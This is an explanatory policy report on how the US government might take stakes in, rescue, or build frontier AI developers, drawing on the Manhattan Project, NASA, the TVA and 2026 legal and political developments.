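The idea of public shareholdings in AI developers came partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised it with the administration in early 2025, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). His version resembled OpenAI's later proposal for AI firms to donate shares to a public wealth fund.

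On 5 June 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering stakes in AI companies. He said there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026). He wanted people to share in the profits, partly so that they would like AI more, and did not mention directing research.

In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was in preliminary talks about giving the government a 5% stake. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). According to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*, the plan was meant to ease tension with the administration, which had reportedly delayed some model releases over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic and the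 administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was asked in a television interview on 16 September whether the government should take ownership stakes. He said "I hope not" and "We don't want government to get in the middle", BOL News reported. Michael had earlier negotiated with Anthropic over its restrictions on military use. That is consistent with opposing ownership stakes if he cares about what the Pentagon can do with a model and not about who owns the company.

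Trump was more open to shareholdings in an interview with TIME (2026) on 28 September. He said he would not nationalise the frontier developers, but when asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). This noncommittal reply is the clearest first-hand statement of his position.

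Senator Bernie Sanders's 50% tax, payable in shares, would go much further than a 5% stake. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, fills in the terms:

- The tax applies 90 days after the law passes. The revenue threshold counts receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies that reach it later have 90 days to pay.
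- Companies have the same 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest of the business.
- The seven commissioners who run the fund include one each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. No more than four can belong to one party.
- They must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.
- The fund pays out 5% of its value each year for direct payments and public services, and can't use its money to bail out AI companies.

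National security isn't among the commissioners' goals. The annual payout could also erode their power, because frontier developers that reinvest everything pay no dividends, and the fund might have to sell a twentieth of its shares every year. After ten years of such sales, its stake in a company would fall from half to about 30%. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, an account of the earlier announcement, also mentioned equal board representation. The bill's summary gives the commission votes but doesn't mention board seats.

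The most ambitious of these proposals comes from an August essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the markets, the government should turn them into public agencies. The research side would operate like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would own the computing side and run it like a water or electricity utility. Schneier and Sanders think the companies are likely to fail because new models lose their value within months and free Chinese and open-source models are close behind.

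This would be government-led AI development, but its aims would differ from those of a race to AGI. Schneier and Sanders want the laboratories to make AI useful and stop trying to replace people. They would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Losing those researchers would be a serious problem for any government that wanted to stay at the frontier, unless the crash had also left them without better jobs to take.

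### What 5% of OpenAI would carry

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company sought in September, $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation of its November funding round, and $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation used in the July reports. Even if the government could sell the shares for $70 billion, the money would cover less than six months of a project costing $150 billion a year.

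The stake would come with few powers. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, so a government with 5% of the ordinary shares couldn't choose any. It could vote on some major transactions and ask to inspect certain records. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue if directors ignore that purpose, so the government could too. None of these powers would let officials decide which models OpenAI trains or who can use them.

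Negotiators could add a board seat, advance notice of training runs, or a veto over releases. Those terms would matter far more than whether the stake was 2% or 10%. No such terms were reported in the July talks, which were still conceptual.

A stake could also make the government less willing to restrain the company. A 2% holding in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out. An official deciding whether to delay a risky model would know that the delay might cost the Treasury billions. But a government that owned the same share of every developer would have less reason to favour one over another.

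### Whether an agency could acquire the shares

No existing law clearly authorises an agency to buy a general stake in an AI developer. In June, Stan (2026) went further in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reporting that no legal mechanism exists. But the administration has gone ahead elsewhere without waiting for clear authority. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion in total. Analysts told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Mint, that many of them used structures with "untested legal authority".

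The most likely sources of authority all have problems. The CHIPS Act funds semiconductor production, and OpenAI could argue that this covers its chip projects but not its models. In 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act's funding powers to buy preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths company. Those powers cover "critical technology" and are broad enough that a lawyer could try relying on them, but the $400 million the Pentagon spent on MP Materials is less than 1% of a $70 billion stake. Congress explicitly gave one agency, the International Development Finance Corporation, the power to buy shares, but mainly to support projects abroad.

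A donation would avoid the need for an appropriation. But under its general gift statute, the Treasury can accept shares only on condition that it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the public debt. That would rule out a permanent holding, and Congress would have to authorise any payments to the public. OpenAI's other shareholders might also sue its directors for giving away $70 billion. The directors would need to show that the company got something in return, such as better relations with Washington.

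That defence would raise a problem for the government. If officials withheld approval for a model until OpenAI handed over shares, the company could call the demand an illegal exaction, as Wheeler called the AIG deal. His ruling isn't binding, but as the injured company, OpenAI wouldn't face the standing problem that defeated Starr. It would, however, have to be willing to sue an administration whose goodwill it had just tried to win.

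### Whether a developer is likely to need rescuing

Anthropic looks unlikely to need a rescue in the next year. Its November listing and the private placements planned alongside it were to raise more than $100 billion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), and it had only $6.2 billion of debt before the listing (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026).

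Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of its financing agreements, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of those agreements were notes convertible into shares, which became more expensive for the company as its valuation rose, so the loss mainly reflects investors' enthusiasm.

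The computing commitments are a more serious risk. Of the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend, $70 billion is due in the next 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the payments due would take all of its revenue before it paid any staff. The new cash covers the gap for now. If growth stalled, Anthropic would have to go back to investors repeatedly, and the Nasdaq index had already fallen more than 11% between early October and the listing.

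OpenAI is more exposed. Its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter was about as much as it raised in the first part of its November funding round. It doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027, and a long market slump before then could leave it short of money quite quickly.

Even if an AI developer were failing, the government might not rescue it. Microsoft or Google could buy the developer's models and hire its staff, although competition officials might object. The government saved AIG mainly to protect the banks that depended on it. The equivalent firms today are the data-centre builders and cloud companies that have borrowed or spent heavily in reliance on developers' promises. Officials worried about a financial crisis might rescue those firms and let the developer fail.

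If the government did want the developer, bankruptcy would be the cheapest time to buy it. A bankrupt company can usually reject contracts, so a buyer could acquire the model weights and hire the research staff without taking on most of the computing contracts, which it would inherit if it bought the shares. The buyer would still need computers, but it could negotiate new contracts with suppliers who had just lost their largest customer.

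The president would need Congress for this, since the old rescue funds have closed and the government's power to wind up large failing firms covers only financial companies. Creating a new federal corporation to make the purchase would also require a statute. A divided government could still pass the necessary legislation. In 2008 a Republican president and a Democratic Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, even though the House rejected the first version.

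The government's degree of control would depend on the legislation Congress wrote in those two weeks. Under terms like those of the General Motors rescue, the Treasury could own most of a developer and leave its research to the managers. Under a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's, a federal official could, the next day, tell the developer what to train.

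## How was the Manhattan Project organised, and could that be repeated?

Companies and universities carried out the Manhattan Project under government contract. The Army set the goal, funded the work and owned the main plants, while firms such as DuPont built and ran them. A government could use much the same arrangement for AI, but the circumstances would be much harder to reproduce. In 1942 the country was at war, no company had an existing business in atomic bombs, and officials could spend $2 billion without telling most of Congress what it was for.

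### From a committee to an Army command

The federal effort began slowly. President Roosevelt set up a Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that Germany might be supporting research that could lead to a bomb. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for work at Columbia University (Department of Energy, *Committee on Uranium*). University scientists did most of the other early research with money from private foundations (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010).

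Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, wanted a stronger scientific agency with access to the president. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved his proposal for the National Defense Research Committee in a meeting of less than ten minutes. The committee took over the uranium work and could pay for research, but it lacked the authority to develop and buy new weapons. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order to fill that gap, and put Bush in charge. Neither body needed a new Act of Congress.

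Roosevelt kept research separate from production at first. In October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to build nothing without further permission. British scientists had recently estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare isotope, would be enough for an enormous explosion. An American review reached broadly the same conclusion in November. In January 1942 Roosevelt approved the review's report in a handwritten note and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

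The project next had to build factories, which the scientists had no experience of doing. In June 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over plant design, purchasing and the choice of sites, and in August it created the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first headquarters in New York. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer whose work included building the Pentagon, took command of the whole project in September. Within two days he had moved to buy the main site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for materials. A three-member committee from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office oversaw him.

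On 28 December 1942, Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale plants that itemised $500 million. By May 1943, Bush's office had handed over its research contracts and largely left the project. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project, since each approval followed from earlier and smaller ones. A national AI project could grow in the same way. A president could set up the first committees by executive order, as Roosevelt did, but would find it much harder to pay for the later stages as he did.

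### How officials hid the money

The Army paid for the bomb with funds for the Corps of Engineers and a broad War Department account called "Expediting Production", and never openly asked Congress for money to build it. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) wrote that, as under secretary of war, he had told House appropriators in closed sessions that a secret project explained some of the large requests. In February 1945 he told one subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and its members did not object when he declined to answer several other questions.

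Accounts differ over how much officials told the few congressional leaders who helped fund the project. In February 1944 these leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) calls essentially a "blank check". According to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, they helped to pass $800 million secretly, and only seven or eight members of Congress knew about it. The Congressional Research Service thinks even the leaders remained uninformed.

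Other members of Congress became suspicious, partly because their constituents worked at the sites. A Senate committee under Harry Truman decided to visit the plutonium works in Washington state, but the War Department refused access. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation, and Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads to satisfy him for the time being.

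A president could not hide an AI project of comparable size as easily as Roosevelt hid the Manhattan Project. Congress still funds secret military programmes, and for the most sensitive ones the Pentagon may brief only senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees. But the bomb took about 1% of federal spending at its peak, during a war that dominated the budget. A project taking the same share of GDP as the bomb did would cost about $120 billion a year today, roughly an eighth of the defence budget. Congress normally lets the Pentagon move less than a tenth of that $120 billion between accounts on its own authority. Roosevelt's party also controlled both chambers, while the current president's opponents will chair the armed services and appropriations committees from January 2027.

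### How companies and universities did the work

In December 1941 the First War Powers Act let the president exempt war agencies from most of the usual contracting laws. Groves could therefore choose a company, send it a letter of intent and settle the details later. The act banned fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded contractors for overspending, but it allowed the government to reimburse a company's costs and add a fixed fee.

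DuPont, a chemical and explosives company, got the best-known contract of this kind. Groves wanted it to design, build and run the plutonium plants. Its executives hesitated because the process was far outside their experience and they were short of engineers. Their review found that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. DuPont still accepted Groves's letter of intent on 1 December 1942, the day before scientists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

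DuPont took a fee of one dollar because critics had called it a war profiteer after the First World War. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government paid all the company's costs, protected it against losses and liabilities, and received any patent rights. DuPont insisted on complete control of the engineering, which reduced the Chicago scientists to a supporting role and caused some friction. Groves had no objection, because he wanted plutonium quickly and didn't need to manage the construction himself.

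DuPont asked for a replacement soon after the war, resisted a plea from Patterson to stay, and left Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, in 1946. In 1950 it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb programme, again for one dollar and with the patents going to the government, as TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reported. It ran that plant until 1989.

The government could still offer an AI company similar protection. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise defence agencies to relax some contracting rules during a national emergency and to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The one-dollar fee would be harder to repeat. DuPont could give up its profit and patents because it expected to make its money elsewhere, whereas a frontier developer that gave up its models would be giving up its main business.

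Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was run by a university rather than a company. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, first planned to make the scientists Army officers. Several physicists they wanted to recruit objected, so the University of California ran the laboratory under contract from 1943, employing the civilian staff and buying supplies. The Army owned the site and controlled access to it, and Oppenheimer directed the research.

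Los Alamos was an early contractor-operated laboratory, in which the government owns the facilities while a university or company employs the people. It could hire scientists without putting them in uniform or on the civil service payroll. The Department of Energy's *History* traces the first national laboratories to these wartime sites. The University of California ran Los Alamos on its own until 2006 and is still part of the group that operates it.

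The government also used patents to keep control of what its contractors invented. *General Patents*, a volume of the project's official history, describes how a presidential directive led officials to add a short contract clause assigning rights in inventions to the government. By the end of 1946, patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved about 2,100 patent applications, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. In an AI project, contracts would also have to cover model weights and training methods, which companies protect mainly as trade secrets.

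### Cost and workforce

The project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, roughly 15 times an early estimate of $148 million. The Congressional Research Service converts the total to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which would be about $35 billion now. In the peak year, spending reached 0.4% of GDP.

The Congressional Research Service dates the project's peak spending to 1946, but this looks like a mistake. Official monthly figures show that the project spent $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. National output in 1944 was about $224 billion, so spending that year was the same 0.4% of output.

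Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on industrial plants. According to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of spending to the end of 1945, Hanford for 21% and Los Alamos for 4%. The engineers didn't know which way of making bomb material would work, so they built several kinds of plant at once and skipped the usual small trial versions. For the government, losing a year would have been worse than wasting money on a failed process.

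The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Workers left constantly, especially in construction, and about a fifth of Hanford's construction workforce turned over each month. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people worked on the project before the war ended. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand at most.

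A later study of the power records, cited by Wellerstein, found that the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge site used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the country. Gosling's figure of a seventh, a popular measure of the project's scale, is probably wrong.

### Differences from frontier AI

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the expertise at the start? | University scientists and industrial engineers | Private AI developers |
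| How much had private investors spent? | Little, mostly foundation grants | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Who wanted the product? | The government | Consumers, businesses and governments |
| What was secret? | The purpose, most sites and the results | Mainly model weights and some research methods |
| Was there one finished product? | Yes, a working bomb | No, developers keep replacing their models |

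The government created the atomic bomb industry, so there were no powerful owners to buy out. It brought together university scientists, who knew the physics, and companies that knew how to build large plants. AI developers, by contrast, have already brought scientists, engineers and computers together, and their staff often own shares.

Large technology companies now plan to spend far more than a national project on the Manhattan Project's scale would. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. That is about 2.4% of GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and equivalent to spending that project's entire cost every two and a half weeks. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services rather than frontier AI research, but even half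 of it would be about three times the $120 billion that a national project on that scale would get.

In the 1940s, only the government would pay for unproven factories on this scale. Investors already fund unproven AI facilities on that scale, often with more money than Congress is likely to provide. A national project would therefore need to offer something besides funding, such as protection from foreign spies, faster permits, secure sites or the power to combine several companies' chips. If it only built another large data centre, it would probably be one competitor among several.

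Commercial demand also makes exclusive government control more expensive than it was in the Manhattan Project, which had no commercial customers for its plutonium. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. If the government stopped the company from selling to anyone else, it would have to replace or forgo that revenue. It could let sales continue, but then the project and the customers would compete for the same computers.

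A bomb was also easier to specify than a general AI system. The April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* estimated that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and said the weapon should help end the war sooner. Officials could tell whether the project had succeeded by exploding one. AGI has no agreed definition, and a model that passes a test this year may look weak next year. An AI project could set a narrower target, such as finding flaws in military software more reliably than any existing system, but it would still need newer models after meeting that target.

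The Manhattan Project and a national AI project are more alike on the industrial side. Both need huge facilities, scarce materials and a great deal of electricity, and in both it makes sense to try several methods at once. The government could own a data centre and hire a company to run it, as it did with the plants at Oak Ridge, but it would still need people who understood the research to choose what to train there.

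### Security against espionage

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI base much of their case for a national project on the risk of theft. They argue that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. A company could therefore get close to superintelligence and still lose its lead, because Chinese agents could copy its work, sabotage its next steps and give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish.

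They doubt that the companies will solve this themselves. One former OpenAI researcher told them that a company improving its security could fall behind, though he was guessing at his former employer's reasoning. They also worry that an enemy could alter computer parts made in China before delivery. Since a developer can't easily replace those parts later, they want a new data centre with security designed in from the start. The project would work with American intelligence agencies, which would protect it and disrupt rival projects abroad.

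Much of their evidence is hard to check because many of the more than 100 specialists they interviewed are unnamed and they redacted parts of their document. They also cite public cases, including those of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data. These cases show that Chinese spies target the industry and sometimes succeed, but they don't confirm some insiders' claim that China has copied the leading models' weights. Still, a foreign intelligence service has such strong reasons to try that it would be unwise to assume it always fails.

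The Manhattan Project suggests that a government takeover of AI development might not stop spies. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, both passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. Army guards and remote sites did little to stop a trusted scientist from describing what he knew. An AI project could give far fewer people access to its most valuable files. But anyone who copied the weights would have a working model, whereas the Soviets still had to build their own plants after obtaining the bomb secrets.

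Strict screening would also exclude some talented researchers. In 1940 Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the uranium committee because the Army and Navy wanted them excluded, even though these scientists had been the committee's main source of scientific support. The next year he put Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist, in charge of its theoretical work. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals, which they treat as a serious risk. A project that excluded all of them might be safer from some spies, but it would lack researchers whom its competitors could hire.

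Harris and Harris's argument is strongest on security. A company can't run its own counterintelligence service, and it may reasonably fear that rivals will overtake it if it slows down to secure its systems. But the government could vet staff, test defences and pay for a secure data centre without deciding what the company trained there. Harris and Harris themselves recommend some steps that wouldn't require a full project. The case for the government taking control is stronger if developers refuse those measures, or if officials find that commercial deadlines keep undermining them.

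### The general-purpose technology reply

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is a Lawfare essay by Matt Chessen, a former diplomat now at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence gives one country a decisive advantage. Because they expect AGI to be useful in many fields, they think the country that applies it best will gain the most. They would prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo.

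They also think secrecy would backfire. The main methods are already known around the world, and a closed military project could make Americans trust AI less. It might also push China into a race to build power stations and data centres, which China is good at. Their nuclear comparison is a useful warning about public opinion, though reactors have also struggled because they are expensive and slow to build.

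Chessen and Martell are right about most current uses of AI. Businesses buy the same models for programming, research and customer service, and a government that withheld them from the public would lose much of their value. Harris and Harris partly accept this, because they want the project to eventually give ordinary Americans access to the technology.

Even a general-purpose technology can produce a particular capability that gives one side a large advantage. A model that could break into most of an enemy's military networks would matter long before businesses learned to use it well. If AI could also speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. Both possibilities are good reasons to guard the newest models more closely than ordinary software, though neither proves that superintelligence would bring permanent dominance.

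Chessen and Martell also want to protect expensive models from theft, so the disagreement is over how much else to keep secret. The government could plausibly guard the weights of one new model for months while companies sold older models. Keeping the underlying methods secret for years would be much harder, because thousands of researchers already know many of them.

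## Could the government set up a public body to build AI itself?

Congress could create a public AI developer, and a president could start a small one inside a national laboratory without a new law. Either would begin years behind private AI companies. The main American precedents, NASA and the Tennessee Valley Authority, are less encouraging than they look because both started with working facilities.

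### Four legal forms

The simplest form of public body is an executive agency such as NASA, which one administrator runs under the president. In a multi-member commission, several people share that authority and decide by vote. Most commissions regulate industries, but the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories in 1947 and ran the nuclear weapons programme until the 1970s. A government corporation usually sells something to the public. A federally funded research centre is a laboratory that a contractor runs for an agency, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way.

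| Form | Who creates it? | Who can dismiss its head? | Who pays? | Does it escape civil-service pay and procurement rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Congress | The president | Congress, usually each year | Only where Congress grants exceptions |
| Multi-member commission | Congress | The president, probably at will since June 2026 | Congress, usually each year | Only where Congress grants exceptions |
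| Government corporation | Congress, by a specific law | Usually its board, whose members the president can probably dismiss | Customers and lenders, often after early help from Congress | Often, if its charter exempts it |
| Federally funded research centre | An agency, by contract | The contractor, usually with the agency's agreement | The agency, from its appropriation | Mostly, because the staff work for the contractor |

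Pay would be a major issue for a public AI body because the main civil-service scale stops just under $200,000 a year, far below what frontier developers offer. A research centre can pay more, but the government normally reimburses at most about $670,000 a year per employee. Agencies can make exceptions to this limit for scientists and engineers.

A government corporation's freedom from federal laws depends on its charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* explains that these bodies are federal agencies and must follow the laws that govern agencies unless Congress exempts them. Congress has found it politically easier to exempt corporations than ordinary departments, but the results vary widely. In the 1990s GAO, Congress's audit office, asked corporations about 15 federal laws. Its report *Government Corporations* shows that the Federal Housing Administration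 reported following 14 of them in full and Amtrak, the passenger railroad, only two.

A research centre is the only one of the four that a president could start without a new statute. The Energy Department already has authority to hire laboratory contractors, so it could assign one to train large models if it had the money. Procurement rules have long reserved these centres for needs that existing contractors can't meet as effectively, and OpenAI or Google would say they already meet this one. Officials could answer that they need a model whose weights and restrictions they control, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence.

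### Why a corporation needs its own law

Federal corporations multiplied during the Depression and the Second World War. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 set common rules for their budgets and audits. It also required an agency to have a law "specifically authorizing the action" before establishing or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency, a requirement now found in 31 U.S.C. 9102.

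The Pentagon therefore couldn't incorporate a National AI Company in Delaware and give it a defence budget. Because the law also covers acquiring a company, an agency couldn't buy a developer and run it as an arm of the government either. Officials could argue that a company in which the government merely owns shares isn't acting as an agency, which may be why nobody has used this law against the Intel deal. That argument would weaken as the company took more orders from officials.

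Congress can't exempt a government corporation from the Constitution. It declared in Amtrak's charter that the railroad was not part of the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) that the First Amendment bound Amtrak anyway. Users who believed a public AI developer had cut them off because of their political views could therefore sue it under the First Amendment. Private developers don't face that claim, and neither did Comsat, the satellite company that Congress chartered in 1962 with private shareholders.

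President Truman thought the corporate form suited programmes that earn revenue, could cover their own costs and deal with the public as a business does. A developer that sold access to its models would fit that description well, but a secret military project would not, because it would have no outside customers and would depend on Congress for money every year. The president would still have some control over a corporation with customers, because it must send him an annual budget, which he can change before it goes to Congress.

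### NASA

Congress created NASA in July 1958, nine months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It opened on 1 October with about 8,000 people, three large laboratories and a $100 million budget, all from an existing aeronautics agency. It soon took over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran under contract, and the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun. The act that created NASA also let the agency's administrator pay up to 260 specialists outside the normal civil-service scales.

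NASA could grow quickly because it had experienced engineers from the beginning. President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, and the agency achieved it in July 1969. NASA's budget, of which Apollo was the largest part, peaked at $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966. That was 4.4% of federal spending and about 0.75% of GDP. The same share of GDP would be roughly $225 billion a year now.

Between 80% and 90% of NASA's money went to contractors. In the mid-1960s, contractors employed about 377,000 people on its programmes, while NASA had roughly 36,000 staff. But those staff knew enough to write the specifications, test what the contractors delivered and reject bad work.

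An AI agency that copied this would spend most of its budget with OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies, so it would be a partnership in practice. The agency would lead the work only if its own researchers could tell a contractor what to train and could judge the result themselves. The government would need to recruit those researchers first, since no federal laboratory employs a large team that has built a frontier model.

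Apollo also had an end point, and by 1975 NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to about 1%. A public AI developer would need to keep building new models, so Congress would have to keep funding it long after its first success.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

President Roosevelt signed the Tennessee Valley Authority Act in May 1933. The TVA was to control floods, improve navigation, make fertiliser and generate electricity in a poor region of the South. Congress gave it a three-member board with nine-year terms, the power to condemn land, and its own personnel system outside the civil service. The TVA also took over Wilson Dam and two chemical plants that the government had built at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, for the First World War.

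Private power companies tried to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in court. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the government could sell electricity from Wilson Dam, because it had built the dam lawfully for defence and navigation and could dispose of what the dam produced. Three years later, in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. TVA*, it ruled that the companies had no legal right to be free from competition by the TVA. The leading plaintiff then sold its electricity business to the TVA and local public bodies for $78.6 million.

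These cases would help a public AI developer. Anthropic probably couldn't sue it just for offering a cheaper model, and the government could sell access to a system it had built for defence. The developer would still need to stay within the powers its statute gave it. If Congress authorised it to build models only for federal agencies, competitors might have stronger grounds to challenge sales to businesses.

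Congress paid for the early dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), but since 1959 the TVA has had to finance its power programme from sales and from bonds that the Treasury doesn't guarantee. Congress has limited its outstanding bonds to $30 billion since 1979. The TVA now takes in more than $12 billion a year and receives no regular appropriations. It can also pay its chief executive several million dollars a year, far above the civil-service scale.

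A public AI developer would find it harder to finance itself than the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) does. The TVA sells electricity from plants that last for decades, and most of its customers have no other supplier. An AI model loses its value much sooner, and its users can switch to a competitor within hours. Lenders would probably want a federal guarantee or a long contract with the Pentagon before financing a public data centre.

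### How independent it could be

The TVA's independence always had limits. In 1938 Roosevelt dismissed its chairman, Arthur Morgan, who had accused his fellow directors of dishonesty and then refused to produce evidence. An appeals court upheld the dismissal. In 2025 President Trump removed enough directors to leave the board without a quorum for months.

A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 gave presidents more power over commissions too. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that six justices held that restriction unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case that had protected such commissioners. They reasoned that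 the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss the people who use it.

The justices said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing, but they did not define the power fully. A public body that only trained models might do none of these things, so its lawyers could argue that Congress may still protect its board from removal by the president.

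That argument would probably fail. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a second ruling that day, the justices kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission founded in 2027 would have no such history, and building systems for the armed forces looks like executive work.

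In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked how similar the Federal Reserve must stay to its forerunners to keep its exemption. Supporters of an independent AI board could exploit that uncertainty, but basing a plan for controlling powerful AI on winning the case would be a large risk.

Congress could put other checks in the founding law, such as Senate confirmation of the board, a quorum before the board acts, or a two-thirds vote of the members before the body supplies a model for uses such as domestic surveillance. On a board divided between the parties, a two-thirds vote would usually require persuading at least one member of the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency or paralyse it. A president who wanted to stop the work could also take advantage of a quorum rule by dismissing members until too few remained, as happened at the TVA.

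Congress would need to add these checks at the start. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that taking power back from an agency later may require enough votes to override a veto, because few presidents would sign away their own authority.

A laboratory run by a contractor gives its director more protection than any federal board now can, because the director works for a university or company and the president can't simply dismiss him. But officials could cut his budget or replace the contractor when its contract ends, and over several years that could matter more than his protection from dismissal.

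A president leading a national project might see being able to dismiss officials easily as an advantage, because it makes his instructions harder to ignore. The danger is that the same power would let him use the country's most capable AI system for his own political purposes, because few people could refuse him and keep their jobs.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It puts the energy secretary in charge of the work, with general leadership from the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

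The plan would connect the department's 17 laboratories through one platform. Researchers would use it to access supercomputers, federal scientific data, robotic laboratories and AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of work on their own). The order also calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models trained for fields such as chemistry or fusion. The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

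The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business among the organizations that signed memorandums of understanding in December 2025. The memorandums express an intention to work together. Nothing the department has published suggests that officials can decide what the developers train.

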